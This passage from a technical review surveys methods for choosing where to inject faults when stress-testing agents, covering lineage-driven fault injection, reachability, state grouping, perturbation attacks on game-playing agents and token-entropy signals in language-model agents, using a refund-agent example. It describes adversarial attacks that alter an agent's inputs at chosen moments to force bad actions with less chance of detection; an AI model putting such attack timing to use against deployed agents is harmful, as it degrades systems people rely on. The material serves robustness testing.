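*Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) describes a tool that searches systematically for these alternative routes in distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate by exchanging messages. The tool starts from a run that ended well and traces the good outcome back to the messages and data that produced it, which are its lineage. It then looks for a small set of faults that would break every known route to that outcome, and reruns the system with those faults. If the outcome fails, the tool has found a weakness. Otherwise, the new run reveals another route, which the tool includes when it searches again. The tool found a known bug in the replication protocol of Kafka, a widely used messaging system.

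In the refund task, suppose the right order number appears both in the search result and in a receipt that the customer pasted into the chat. The refund depends on the payment service and at least one of these two sources, so a developer can break it by disabling the payment service or by corrupting both the search result and the receipt. Corrupting only the search result may have no effect, because the agent can compare it with the receipt. A developer who ranks steps individually would therefore miss that corrupting these two sources together breaks the refund.

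Lineage also reduces the number of combinations to test. A task with 20 tool calls has 190 possible pairs of faults and 1,140 triples. If the good outcome depends on only five of the calls, only 10 pairs and 10 triples need testing.

Experiments with groups of language-model agents support this idea. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deleted messages that carried evidence from a worker agent to the agent making the final decision. On website administration tasks that succeeded when no fault was injected, deleting the last handoff reduced success to zero if the evidence had only one route, but success stayed between 94 and 100 percent if a second route carried the same evidence.

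A lost message earlier in the task was often harmless because the worker could fetch the data again. Of 110 matched runs of single-route workflows using one model, 82 later obtained another copy of the data, and 74 of these succeeded. All 28 runs that never obtained another copy failed. Whether this type of fault was harmless or fatal depended largely on whether the missing information was still available somewhere.

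Lineage is harder to establish for a single language-model agent, because the model reads its whole history at every step and any part of it may have influenced the next action. *GraphOPD* (2026), a training method, links an earlier step to a later one if the later action explicitly refers to something the earlier step changed. This rule needs no extra model calls. A similar rule for tool results would link the order search to the refund, because the order number from the search reappears in the refund call. But it would miss the effect of an omission. If the search silently drops the second order, no later action will refer to it.

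### Moves that can't be taken back

Work on side effects offers a way to measure how much an action closes off. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, compare the state after an action with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

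In this formula $s_t$ is the actual state, $s'_t$ is the state after doing nothing, and $|S|$ is the number of states. $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$; in the simplest version it is 1 if $y$ is reachable and 0 if not. The result is the average loss of reachability over all states. A simpler measure checks only whether the agent can return to its starting state, so it scores breaking one vase and breaking two as equally bad. In small grid worlds designed to expose bad incentives, relative reachability avoided those incentives when the baseline was to do nothing at each step, while simpler alternatives did not.

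Reachability measures how permanent a step's effects are, but not how harmful they are. In the refund task, the right refund and the wrong one each rule out one of the two endings, so they score about the same. A developer can use reachability to find the payment step, but needs something else to tell how often the agent gets it wrong or how much harm a mistake does.

Computing reachability requires a map of the task. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) instead learns reversibility from the order of events. It trains a classifier to guess which of two observations came first. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes this classifier as predicting whether a transition is more likely than its reverse. If the order is always the same, as with a glass that is whole and then broken, the change is probably irreversible. In some simple test environments, agents that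 used this estimate learned never to fail and to cause no side effects, without any reward.

However, an agent may do things in a fixed order only out of habit. If it always reads the refund policy before searching for the customer's order, the classifier may treat the search as irreversible, although the agent could do either first. *Learning to Undo* (2025) identifies other weaknesses. The method looks only within a fixed time window, so it can miss a long route back to an earlier state, and it uses a single cutoff for all situations.

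A more extreme case is a dead end, a state from which every continuation fails. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) proposes a limit on exploration, under which an agent should take an action with probability at most $\lambda$ if that action leads to a dead end with probability at least $1-\lambda$. For example, if an action has a 90 percent chance of leading to a dead end, the agent should take it at most 10 percent of the time. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-Risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to hospital records. It reports evidence of dead ends among intensive-care patients with sepsis, and differences between the treatments that its rule classed as safe and those that doctors gave.

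Dead ends are useful mainly for ruling steps out. No choice at a dead end can change the result, so the action gap and the value spread are both zero, and a fault there is wasted. State C in the previous section, where the wrong refund has already gone out, is almost a dead end. It is better to place the fault earlier, while the agent can still avoid the mistake.

All of these ideas need a sensible definition of a state. If the state is the agent's whole text history, no state recurs, because the history only grows, and even reading a policy page looks irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) avoids this by separating what the agent has read from what it has changed in the world. A developer can always delete text from the history, but an irreversible action permanently rules out some outcomes that were reachable before.

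A narrow definition of the state can produce the opposite result. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) describes an agent that moves from word to word, where the state is only the current word. Of its 645 states, 630 were reachable from one another, so almost nothing was irreversible.

### When two histories count as the same state

To build a graph from an agent's runs, a developer needs a rule for grouping steps whose histories differ. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest rule, which groups steps where the environment is in exactly the same state. The method runs the same task eight times and scores each action by its later reward minus its group's average. This roughly estimates the relative value of each action without extra runs. In one example, several visits to the same page of search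 results in an online shop were enough to rank clicking the right item above clicking a wrong one, and both above moving to the next page.

Exact matching works well in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Feng and colleagues found that over 65 percent of states recurred. *PGPO* (2026), which counts actions instead of states, reports that only 3.2 percent of actions fell in groups of one and 81 percent in groups of eight or more. But even a large group is uninformative if all the runs take the same action, because there is no other action to compare it with. Late in training, most groups in Feng and colleagues' experiment contained six to eight steps, which suggests that all eight runs were following much the same path.

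Household chores are also an easy case, because the simulator has a limited set of rooms and objects. Feng and colleagues warn that noise or subtle differences may hide matching states in more complex environments. For a support agent, matching the environment alone can also be too coarse. Running searches and reading policy pages don't change the shop's database, so every step before the first write would count as the same state. Matching on tool and arguments separates those steps, but treats two wordings of the same search as different.

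Looser rules merge states that have similar meanings. *Back to the Definition* (2026) includes the agent's own text in the state and merges two states if their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) are similar enough. Other methods connect the merged states into graphs of the task. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) combines all runs into one graph with successful and failed endings, and *RewardFlow* (2026) rewards actions that bring the agent closer to a successful ending. These graphs show only the routes the agent tried, so a state with no observed route to success may be a dead end, or more runs might find a route.

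Yuan, Gong and colleagues (2025) apply betweenness to language-model agents in *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training*. They merge similar observations from 16 runs of a task into a graph, compute each state's betweenness and multiply it by the state's similarity to the task description. Actions that lead to high-scoring states count for more in training. On a simulated shopping site, the trained agent succeeded 82.5 percent of the time, but only 73.2 percent when states were scored by betweenness alone. One likely reason is that many routes pass through generic product-listing pages, whatever the customer wants. Placing faults by raw betweenness would probably waste some on such pages too.

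In *TraceGraph*, Nian, Chen and colleagues (2026) built graphs from 7,329 runs by five models, on tasks from customer service to coding. They grouped steps by features such as the tool, the type of command, the pattern of the result and the file involved, giving rare features more weight. They looked for steps whose removal would split the graph. Human annotators checked 100 crossings at these steps and found at least a minor change of strategy or phase in 82, which is 4.6 times the rate for random consecutive steps. But the links in these graphs join similar steps, not successive ones, so a crossing marks a border between kinds of activity and isn't necessarily a point that every run must pass through.

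Nian and colleagues also marked regions, called traps, where runs tended to end badly. New coding agents that reached steps resembling earlier traps still solved 40.4 percent of the tasks with no help, so traps are not dead ends. Their effect seems to vary by task. In the customer service tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, successful runs entered traps much less often than failed ones. In coding tasks, successful runs were more likely than failed ones to enter a trap and then recover. Nian and colleagues suggest this is because changes to records are harder to undo than bad edits to code. Some of the difference between successful and failed runs is built in, since they defined traps by how runs ended, but that doesn't explain why customer service and coding differ.

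In the refund task, a grouping rule based on similar meaning may merge the right order with the wrong one, because both are for the same headphones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this risk for any environment where small differences in text reflect important differences in state. *STAPO* (2026) uses exact matching for structured observations and similarity for free text. For tool-using agents, a sensible version would compare order numbers, account names and amounts exactly, and allow some variation in everything else.

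## Perturbation experiments on game-playing agents

A developer can compute an action gap or draw a map of a task without disturbing the agent, but it takes an experiment to find out whether disturbances at the chosen steps do more harm. Much of the experimental work uses programs that play computer games. Games suit these tests because a simulator can easily save a position, restore it and play on thousands of times. In most of the experiments, researchers pick some steps, disturb the agent there, and measure how much reward it loses.

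### Attacking when the agent has a strong preference

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to fool game-playing programs with slightly altered images. An earlier attack had altered every frame, which makes detection more likely. Lin and colleagues altered a frame only if the agent strongly preferred one action over another at that moment. Some of their agents came from a training method called A3C, which produces a network that gives each action a probability. For these agents, the strength of preference is

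$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(s,a) - \min_a \pi(s,a)$$

where $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The attack goes ahead if $c(s)$ reaches a threshold, and lowering the threshold means attacking more often. The other agents came from DQN, a method that produces Q values instead of probabilities. For these, the rule first converts the values with the softmax function,

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_k e^{Q(s,a_k)/T}}$$

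with $T$ set to 1, and then subtracts the smallest probability from the largest.

The rule determines only when to attack. For the attack itself, Lin and colleagues searched for a change to the image, smaller than 1 percent of the brightness range, that would make the network choose the action it ranked lowest. In one game of Pong, altering frame 84, when the ball was close to the paddle, made the agent move down instead of up and miss. Altering frame 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the score.

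Across five Atari games, attacking about 25 percent of frames reduced the agents' reward as much, on average, as the earlier attack on every frame. Lin and colleagues did not compare the timing rule with random timing, so this result doesn't show that the rule was a good way to choose frames. If a few mistakes are enough to lose a game, attacking a random quarter of the frames might have worked too.

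The rule also treats a strong preference as a sign of high stakes. This is plausible for a well-trained Pong player, but an agent can strongly prefer one action even when the choice matters little. In state C of the refund example, where the wrong refund has already gone out, an agent that carries on 99 percent of the time has a $c$ of 0.98, although its choice changes the chance of success by only 0.02. In state A, where the agent picks the right order out of two 95 percent of the time, $c$ is only 0.90. The version based on Q values ranks these states correctly, with 0.38 for A and 0.01 for C.

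### Predicting the result of a game from its steps

Later methods look at how games end instead of at the agent's preferences. They belong to explainable reinforcement learning, which tries to make the behaviour of trained programs understandable to people. In 2021, Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, trained a model to predict the final reward of a game from the full sequence of situations and actions. One part of the model summarises each step as a number, taking into account how similar the step is to others in the same game and in other games. The last part is a simple weighted sum:

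$$\hat{y} = \sum_t w_t f_t$$

Here $f_t$ is the number for step $t$, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted reward, and the weight $w_t$ indicates how important the step is.

The method needs only a record of states, actions and rewards, so a developer could in principle apply it to the logs of an agent that runs on a commercial model. But the standard version uses the same weights for every game, so it assigns importance to a step's position in the sequence, regardless of what happens there. This would be a problem for a refund agent, which may reach the payment at step 6 in one run and step 11 in another. Guo and colleagues also describe a variant that computes separate weights for each game.

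A more basic difficulty is that a step can predict the result without causing it. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, where the agent missed the ball. In the refund task, the final message to the customer would predict success very well, but the outcome is already settled by then.

Guo and colleagues therefore introduced a fidelity test, which checks whether the highlighted steps affect the result. It takes the highest-ranked steps of a recorded game and finds the longest unbroken stretch among them. It replays the game up to the start of that stretch, forces random actions until the end of it, and lets the agent finish the game. With $l$ for the length of the stretch, $L$ for the length of the game, $d$ for the change in final reward and $d_{\max}$ for the largest possible change, the score is

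$$\text{fidelity} = \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

If random actions over 5 percent of a game turn a certain win into a certain loss, the score is 3.0. If it takes random actions over 20 percent of the game to do the same, the score is 1.6. Guo and colleagues used the opposite sign, so lower was better.

EDGE scored better than the alternatives in all three games tested. Guo and colleagues also forced random actions at the 30 steps that EDGE most often identified as critical in games the agent had won. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for steps chosen by four other explanation methods. In two contests between simulated robots, EDGE's lead over the best alternative was only 1 or 2 points.

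The fidelity score is less suitable for judging where to put faults, for two reasons. It counts any change in reward, so a random move that rescues a losing game counts as much as one that ruins a winning game. It also favours short stretches. In a game of 200 steps, a single step with an average effect of 5 percent scores 2.3, while a 20-step stretch with an effect of 50 percent scores 1.6.

### Finding the steps that random actions would spoil

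Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, built the disturbance into the method itself. They train a second network, the mask, which decides at every step whether to leave the agent alone or to replace its action with a different one chosen at random. The mask has to randomise actions without changing the agent's expected reward:

$$\min_\theta \; \big|\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\bar{\pi})\big| \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbb{E}[a^e] \geq c$$

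In this formula, $\bar{\pi}$ is the original agent, $\pi_\theta$ is the agent with the mask, and $\eta$ is the expected total reward. The mask's decision $a^e$ is 1 if it randomises the action and 0 otherwise. The critical steps are those where the mask leaves the agent's action unchanged. In Pong, the mask tends to randomise actions while the ball is flying towards the opponent and to leave them unchanged as the ball comes back.

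The condition on the right is a sparsity constraint, which makes the mask randomise at least a share $c$ of the steps. Without it, the mask could reach a perfect score by never interfering. In training, Cheng and colleagues replaced the constraint with a bonus for randomising, multiplied by a weight $w$. They set $w$ to zero in five of the ten environments, so the objective there did not rule out a mask that never interferes. The constraint may matter less in practice than in theory. In the two games where they varied $w$, the fidelity scores hardly changed, although a higher weight made the mask randomise more steps.

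The mask has to override the agent's actions, but it doesn't need access to the inside of the agent's network. It also needs a lot of training, from 20,000 steps in Pong to 80 million in the strategy game StarCraft II. A developer could hardly afford 80 million steps for a language-model agent, where every step is a paid call to a model.

With the trained mask, the agents' rewards changed by 5 percent on average and at most 15 percent, in the card game DouDizhu. StateMask had the highest fidelity score in all ten environments. The clearest evidence comes from an attack in which Cheng and colleagues forced random actions at the 10 percent of steps that each method ranked highest. One rival method, LazyMDP, ranks steps by the maximum action value minus the mean, the measure that Huang and colleagues used for critical states. Another ranks them by state value, the expected reward from that point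 on.

| Environment | Reward change with mask | Loss: StateMask | Loss: max minus mean Q | Loss: EDGE | Loss: state value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.9% | 84.9 | 36.2 | 63.0 | 0.4 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6% | 35.9 | 28.9 | 2.6 | 14.8 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 7.8% | 28.4 | 28.3 | 10.5 | 24.6 |
| StarCraft II | 0.4% | 83.0 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 77.3 |
| Connect 4 | 2.1% | 35.4 | 22.6 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
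| Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.4% | 17.2 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| Breakthrough | 11.0% | 88.7 | 18.9 | 6.5 | 18.0 |
| DouDizhu | 15.0% | 29.9 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 18.6 |
| CartPole | 0.0% | 127.8 | 0.5 | 79.0 | 4.9 |
| Pendulum | 5.6% | 570.8 | 135.2 | 58.8 | 255.8 |

The losses are in percentage points of win rate, except in CartPole and Pendulum, where they are in points of reward. Perturbing the steps StateMask picked caused the largest loss in every environment, although its lead was negligible in Kick-And-Defend and within the noise in Connect 4 and StarCraft II.

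The choice of steps made a large difference in some games. In Pong, the same number of random actions lowered the agent's win rate by 85 points or hardly at all, depending on the steps at which the agent took them. The state-value column also supports the point, made earlier in the discussion of action values, that a measure of how well a run is going can be a very poor guide to where a mistake would do harm. But the table doesn't compare any of the methods with randomly chosen steps, which is the comparison a developer most needs.

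The choice of which steps to attack mattered less when the attack covered more of the game. With random actions at 30 percent of steps, the StarCraft II agent lost 97 points under all four methods, and the You-Shall-Not-Pass agent lost about 62 under three of the four.

The max-minus-mean column is especially relevant here because that measure is the simplest to compute from action values. It did fairly well in four of the environments and badly in CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. One likely reason is that the measure considers a single bad action, after which the agent regains control. One wrong push barely tilts the pole, but several close together can topple it. Inaccurate action values may have contributed to poor results in other games. In at least four of them, including Pong and Breakthrough, the agents had no Q function, so Cheng and colleagues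 had to approximate one.

EDGE's results depend heavily on the set-up. In Guo and colleagues' own attack on You-Shall-Not-Pass, EDGE reduced the agent's performance by 35 points. In Cheng and colleagues' version, the reduction was 2.6 points with 10 percent of steps disturbed and only 11.7 with 30 percent. The two attacks differ in how they set the number of disturbed steps, and perhaps in other details, so neither figure is clearly wrong. But a ranking of methods from one such experiment may not hold in another.

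Cheng and colleagues point out that effects can cancel out in their objective. If randomising one step raises the reward and randomising another lowers it, the mask may treat both steps as unimportant. A similar problem arises when two steps provide the same information, as with the order number that appears in both the search result and the customer's receipt. The mask could randomise either of the steps that read the number, but not both, so the choice of which to leave unchanged would be arbitrary, and a single fault at that step would do no harm.

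### Measuring the lost reward directly

A ranking shows which steps matter more than others, without showing how much any of them matters. Grushin and colleagues measure the amount with true criticality, the loss from random actions introduced earlier. For $n$ random actions, it is

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R]$$

The altered policy $\pi'(t,n)$ chooses actions uniformly at random for $n$ steps from step $t$, and otherwise behaves like the agent. $R$ is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards. The result is in the game's units, so a value of 2 means an expected loss of 2 points of discounted reward.

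To estimate it, Grushin and colleagues let the agent play to step $t$ and save the game. They let the agent continue normally and add up the reward. Then they restore the saved game, force $n$ random actions, let the agent play on and add up the reward again. They repeat the run with random actions at least ten times, and continue until the average loss is accurate to within 0.2 points with 95 percent confidence. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 point, this takes about 96 repetitions.

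Each run stops 459 steps after step $t$. The discount factor is 0.99, so rewards beyond that point would make up only about 1 percent of the total. The normal run doesn't need to be repeated because Atari games are deterministic, meaning that the same actions always lead to the same result. In an environment with randomness, the normal run must be repeated too. If the game can't be saved, all the earlier actions can be replayed from the start, but this works only in a deterministic environment. The method therefore can't be used in an environment that is random and can't be saved.

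The simplest case connects this experiment to the formulas based on action values. Suppose that $n$ is 1, that the agent is greedy (it always takes the action with the highest value), and that its values are exact. Without interference, its expected reward from state $s$ is the value of its best action, $\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$. With one random action, it is the plain average over the set of available actions $A$, because each is equally likely and the agent follows its own policy afterwards. Therefore

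$$c(t,1;\pi) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

which is the maximum minus the mean, or 0.40 in state A.

The result depends on the random draw including the action the agent would have taken anyway. StateMask excludes that action, which multiplies the loss by $|A|/(|A|-1)$. State A has two actions, so its loss doubles to 0.80, which equals the action gap.

If the agent isn't greedy, the first term becomes the average of its action values, weighted by how likely it is to take each action. An agent that picks the right order 95 percent of the time has an expected value of 0.86 in state A, so its true criticality is 0.36. An agent that picks the wrong order 90 percent of the time has an expected value of 0.18. Its true criticality is −0.32, because it would do better by acting at random.

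Grushin and colleagues regard this as a drawback because they want to warn a human supervisor whenever an agent is in danger, even if the agent caused the danger itself. They considered measuring the loss against a perfect player, but finding one can be as hard as solving the problem. For placing faults, the low score is useful because such steps are poor targets.

They also considered variance but rejected it because it can be higher in situations where a random action does less harm, which is relevant to the comparison of measures above. Suppose an agent has 21 possible actions, and its preferred one earns 100 points while each of the others loses 100. The variance is about 1,814, and the expected loss from taking a random action instead of the preferred one is about 190 points. If the rewards are instead spread evenly from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, the variance doubles to about 3,667,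 but the expected loss falls to 100 points.

### From a cheap proxy to a safety margin

True criticality is too slow to compute while an agent is running, so Grushin and colleagues tested how well quick proxies track it. For agents trained with A3C, the proxy was the difference between the largest and smallest log probabilities of the available actions, adapted from Lin and colleagues' rule. For agents trained with APE-X, a method that learns Q values, the proxy was the value spread.

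They ran 1,000 games for each agent and measured true criticality at one step in each game, for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They chose the step at random in half of the games. In the other half, they chose it so that high and low proxy values were about equally common, because high values are rare in normal play. The experiments covered two games, with two agents each, and took about a week on a machine with a single graphics card.

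The proxies tracked true criticality only loosely. In Beamrider, a shooting game, many steps with the highest proxy values had a true criticality of about zero when four or fewer actions were random. For the A3C agent, one random action had little effect unless the proxy was above 5, but 16 in a row did noticeable harm even when the proxy was only 1.

In Pong, the A3C agent's proxy and true criticality did not consistently rise together. The agent played almost perfectly, winning by 20 to 21 points out of 21, but its network seemed to underestimate the importance of situations with a proxy value between 4 and 8. Good play therefore does not guarantee that an agent's preferences reveal its critical moments. The length of the disturbance was also an unreliable guide, since 16 random actions were sometimes more damaging to the APE-X agent than 32.

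Grushin and colleagues handle this noise by bounding true criticality instead of predicting it exactly. For each proxy value and each number $n$ of random actions, they find the level that true criticality stays below in 95 percent of cases. The safety margin is the largest $n$ for which this level, and the level for every smaller $n$ tested, stays within a chosen tolerance. Suppose the 95 percent levels are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4 points for 1, 2, 4 and 8 random actions. With a tolerance of 1 point, the safety margin is 4. They store the safety margins in a table, so looking one up during a game takes almost no time.

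The bounds were fairly reliable on cases left out of the calculation. They should fail 5 percent of the time, and in the worst combination of game, agent and $n$ they failed 7 percent of the time. A loose proxy makes the margins more cautious, because if even a few steps with a low proxy value are critical, the margin has to be small for all steps with that value.

In 100 games of Beamrider, safety margins shrank just before the agent's ship was destroyed. With a tolerance of 1 point, the A3C agent's margin averaged 9.2 actions overall and 2.5 one step before destruction. The APE-X agent's margin fell from 4.7 to 2.0, but it was still 4.5 four steps before destruction, so the warning came late. For the A3C agent, 47 percent of losses came at moments with the lowest 5 percent of safety margins, compared with 22 percent for the APE-X agent. If losses were unrelated to the proxy, about 5 percent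 would fall at those moments, so even with these loose proxies, the shares were about nine and four times what chance would produce.

Those losses happened without any forced actions, so the figures show that the proxies can identify moments when an agent is in trouble. This is related to how much harm a disturbance would do, but isn't the same. More than half of the A3C agent's losses came at moments the 5 percent threshold would have missed.

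### False alarms and misses

*Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) criticises the usual way of testing measures of how critical each step is. Researchers disturb the agent at the highest-scoring steps and see how much reward it loses. If a disturbance there does no harm, that counts against the measure. But researchers don't disturb the agent at low-scoring steps, so they don't notice when one of those is critical.

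If a task has ten decisive steps and a measure finds only two of them, the measure will look perfect in a test that disturbs only the two highest-ranked steps. Finding two may be enough for a developer who wants a quick test and needs only a few steps where a fault is likely to do damage, but not for one who wants to claim that an agent can withstand a fault at any decisive step. To find the steps the measure missed, the developer also has to disturb some low-scoring steps, as Grushin and colleagues did by choosing half of their steps at random.

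Testing the highest-ranked steps is still the usual way to check whether an explanation is faithful, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025). The survey also describes the opposite test, which disturbs the steps ranked as unimportant and checks that little changes. This second test can reveal important steps that the ranking missed. StateMask's comparison of rewards with and without the mask is one example, as expected given that Cheng, Yu and Xing all worked on StateMask too.

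Another kind of evaluation tests whether the chosen steps are useful for another purpose, such as retraining the agent. The survey cites RICE, a method that restarts training from critical states, and a 2025 framework by Liu and Zhu that uses explanations of an agent's mistakes to adjust its rewards. Success in retraining shows that the steps are worth practising, but again doesn't measure how much harm a fault there would do.

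The survey also warns that methods trained on stored games, such as EDGE and the more recent Deep State Identifier, depend on which games are in the collection and are poor at judging situations that never came up in them. This is a serious limitation for fault injection, because a fault often takes the agent into a situation it doesn't meet in normal runs.

The lack of a common classification also makes it hard to compare methods across papers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers selected up to 2024, reports that researchers have not settled on one.

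### Random actions and false information

Most of these experiments force the agent's actions, but a tool fault changes only what the agent sees, so the results apply only partly to fault placement.

A random action is also a much cruder disturbance than most faults. In the earlier formula for the fault effect, it makes every available action equally likely, including absurd ones. A stale order record makes one mistake more likely and leaves the others as unlikely as before. In state B, where the agent words its search, one random action causes an average loss of 0.215, while the two faults described earlier cause losses of 0.017 and about 0.30. An experiment with random actions can't distinguish between these two faults.

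Random actions and false information also differ in how easily the agent can recover afterwards. When the random actions end, a Pong agent sees where the ball and the paddle are and can start to recover. A refund agent forced to select the wrong order, with its information left intact, can still compare the order number with the customer's request and go back. If the order record is false, the agent may have nothing to compare it with. Random actions can therefore understate the harm of a lasting false record. They can also overstate the harm of a fault the agent would notice, such as an error message, because the agent can't respond sensibly while its actions are forced.

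Lin and colleagues' experiment is closer to a real fault in this respect, because it changes the agent's input and lets the agent act on it. But each change was tailored to make a particular network choose its least preferred action. Ordinary faults, such as stale records or timeouts, aren't tailored this way, so they could do much less harm at the same steps.

Grushin and colleagues' procedure would measure the fault effect itself if a false tool result replaced the random actions. Running it at a sample of steps, some with high scores and some chosen at random, would show whether a measure that takes little compute predicts that effect for a given agent and fault.

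## Uncertainty signals inside language-model agents

One candidate for such a measure is the model's uncertainty about what to write next. Before each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and its uncertainty can be read from these probabilities without extra runs. Developers can do this with models they host themselves, but the leading commercial services hide the probabilities, as Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) point out in *Proxy Confidence*.

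### From one token to a whole tool call

The usual summary of these probabilities is the token entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j}$$

Here $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$, and $V$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has a probability of 1 and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Entropy measures uncertainty before the model picks a token. Another signal, available after the pick, is the log-probability of the chosen token, which is −0.05 for a token with a probability of 95 percent and −3.0 for one with a probability of 5 percent.

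A tool call contains many tokens, so a developer has to combine their scores. Suppose a refund call is 30 tokens long, and the only token in doubt is the digit that distinguishes the two order numbers, with an entropy of 0.20. The sum and the maximum are both 0.20, but the average is below 0.01, so averaging almost hides the decision. The sum, however, grows with length. A 200-token call with an entropy of 0.01 at every token scores 2.0, although nothing in it is in doubt. Zhao and colleagues reduce both problems by scoring only the tokens that make up argument values, such as the order number.

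None of these scores works well if the agent reasons in writing before it acts. Once it has written that it will refund the second order, the order number in the tool call is almost certain, even if the agent could as easily have written "first" in its reasoning. To capture that uncertainty, a developer can sample whole actions, merge the equivalent ones, as with the action values earlier, and compute the entropy over the merged groups.

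### Two opposite rules

Huang and colleagues call a state critical when the entropy of the agent's policy is below a threshold, meaning that the agent strongly prefers a few actions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the opposite rule to reasoning models, describing high-entropy tokens as forks that decide which way the reasoning goes.

In the refund task, the low-entropy rule selects state A and the high-entropy rule selects state B. With the probabilities used earlier, the choice of order in state A (95 and 5 percent) has an entropy of 0.20 nats, and the wording of the search in state B (33, 33, 33 and 1 percent) has an entropy of 1.14 nats.

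Part of the conflict comes from how the developer counts actions. The three good searches open the same account, so merging them leaves probabilities of 99 and 1 percent and an entropy of 0.06. B then has the lower entropy, and each rule selects the other state.

The rest of the conflict comes from training. Huang and colleagues used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for acting randomly:

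$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R_t + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

$R_t$ is the ordinary reward, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus for randomness. This training makes low entropy a sign of high stakes, because the agent learns to give up the bonus only where its choice matters. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and the action values used earlier, an ideal agent would choose the right order in state A 99.97 percent of the time. In state C, where the wrong refund has already gone out, it would choose almost at random, reporting the mistake 55 percent of the time.

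Huang and colleagues note that ordinary training can produce an agent that hardly varies its actions, which makes every state look critical. Their agents could also raise their entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment, which is why Huang and colleagues preferred the measure based on action values. Common training methods for reasoning models, such as GRPO and DAPO, don't include a bonus for randomness. When Zhao and colleagues resampled tool calls from two commercial models, 94 to 96 percent were identical, so the low-entropy rule would mark nearly all of them as critical.

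The better rule for placing faults depends on how strong the fault is, as it did for the action gap. Suppose a weak fault divides the odds of choosing the right order in state A by 8, and a strong one divides them by 400. The table shows the fault effect for agents with different levels of initial certainty.

| Chance of right order without the fault | Entropy (nats) | Effect of weak fault | Effect of strong fault |
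|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

A weak fault does most harm to an undecided agent, and a strong one to an agent that is usually right.

### Where reasoning models fork

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve competition mathematics problems and measured the entropy of more than a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words that begin a new line of thought, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait". Making the model's choices less random at these tokens lowered its scores more than making them less random at other tokens.

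They then trained models on only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7.7 points higher on one year's competition and 11.0 points higher on another year's than one trained on all tokens, but the method made little difference for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on the other four fifths worked much worse. These results don't show that errors at high-entropy tokens do more harm, because training can change a choice most easily where the model already tries alternatives.

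The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a more direct test, called pivotal token search. The search estimates the chance of success at the beginning and end of a finished answer by sampling new continuations from each point. If the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, it splits the answer and repeats this on each part until it reaches single tokens. It can miss tokens whose effects cancel out, because it stops splitting a stretch when the two ends have similar chances of success.

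One example in the report is a mathematics problem that GPT-4o started with a 31 percent chance of solving. Each estimate of its chance of success used 529 continuations. The word "negative", which the model had a 31 percent chance of writing, made success likely. Many less probable tokens made little difference to the chance of success, so a low probability alone doesn't make a token pivotal. Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. One began a valid algebraic method that the model carried out less reliably than another.

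There is a mathematical reason why pivotal tokens tend to appear where the model is uncertain. The chance of success before a token is an average over everything the model might write next. If the model writes a token with probability $p$, then

$$S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}} = (1-p)\,(S_{\text{other}} - S_{\text{after}})$$

where $S_{\text{other}}$ is the average chance of success if it writes something else. The change can't exceed $1-p$, so a token with a probability of 95 percent can change the chance of success by at most 5 points.

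This limits how useful pivotal token search is for placing faults. In state A, the right choice raises the chance of success only from 0.86 to 0.90, while the wrong one lowers it to 0.10. With a threshold of 0.2, the search would mark the choice only in the 5 percent of runs where the agent gets it wrong, even though a strong fault there has an effect of 0.72.

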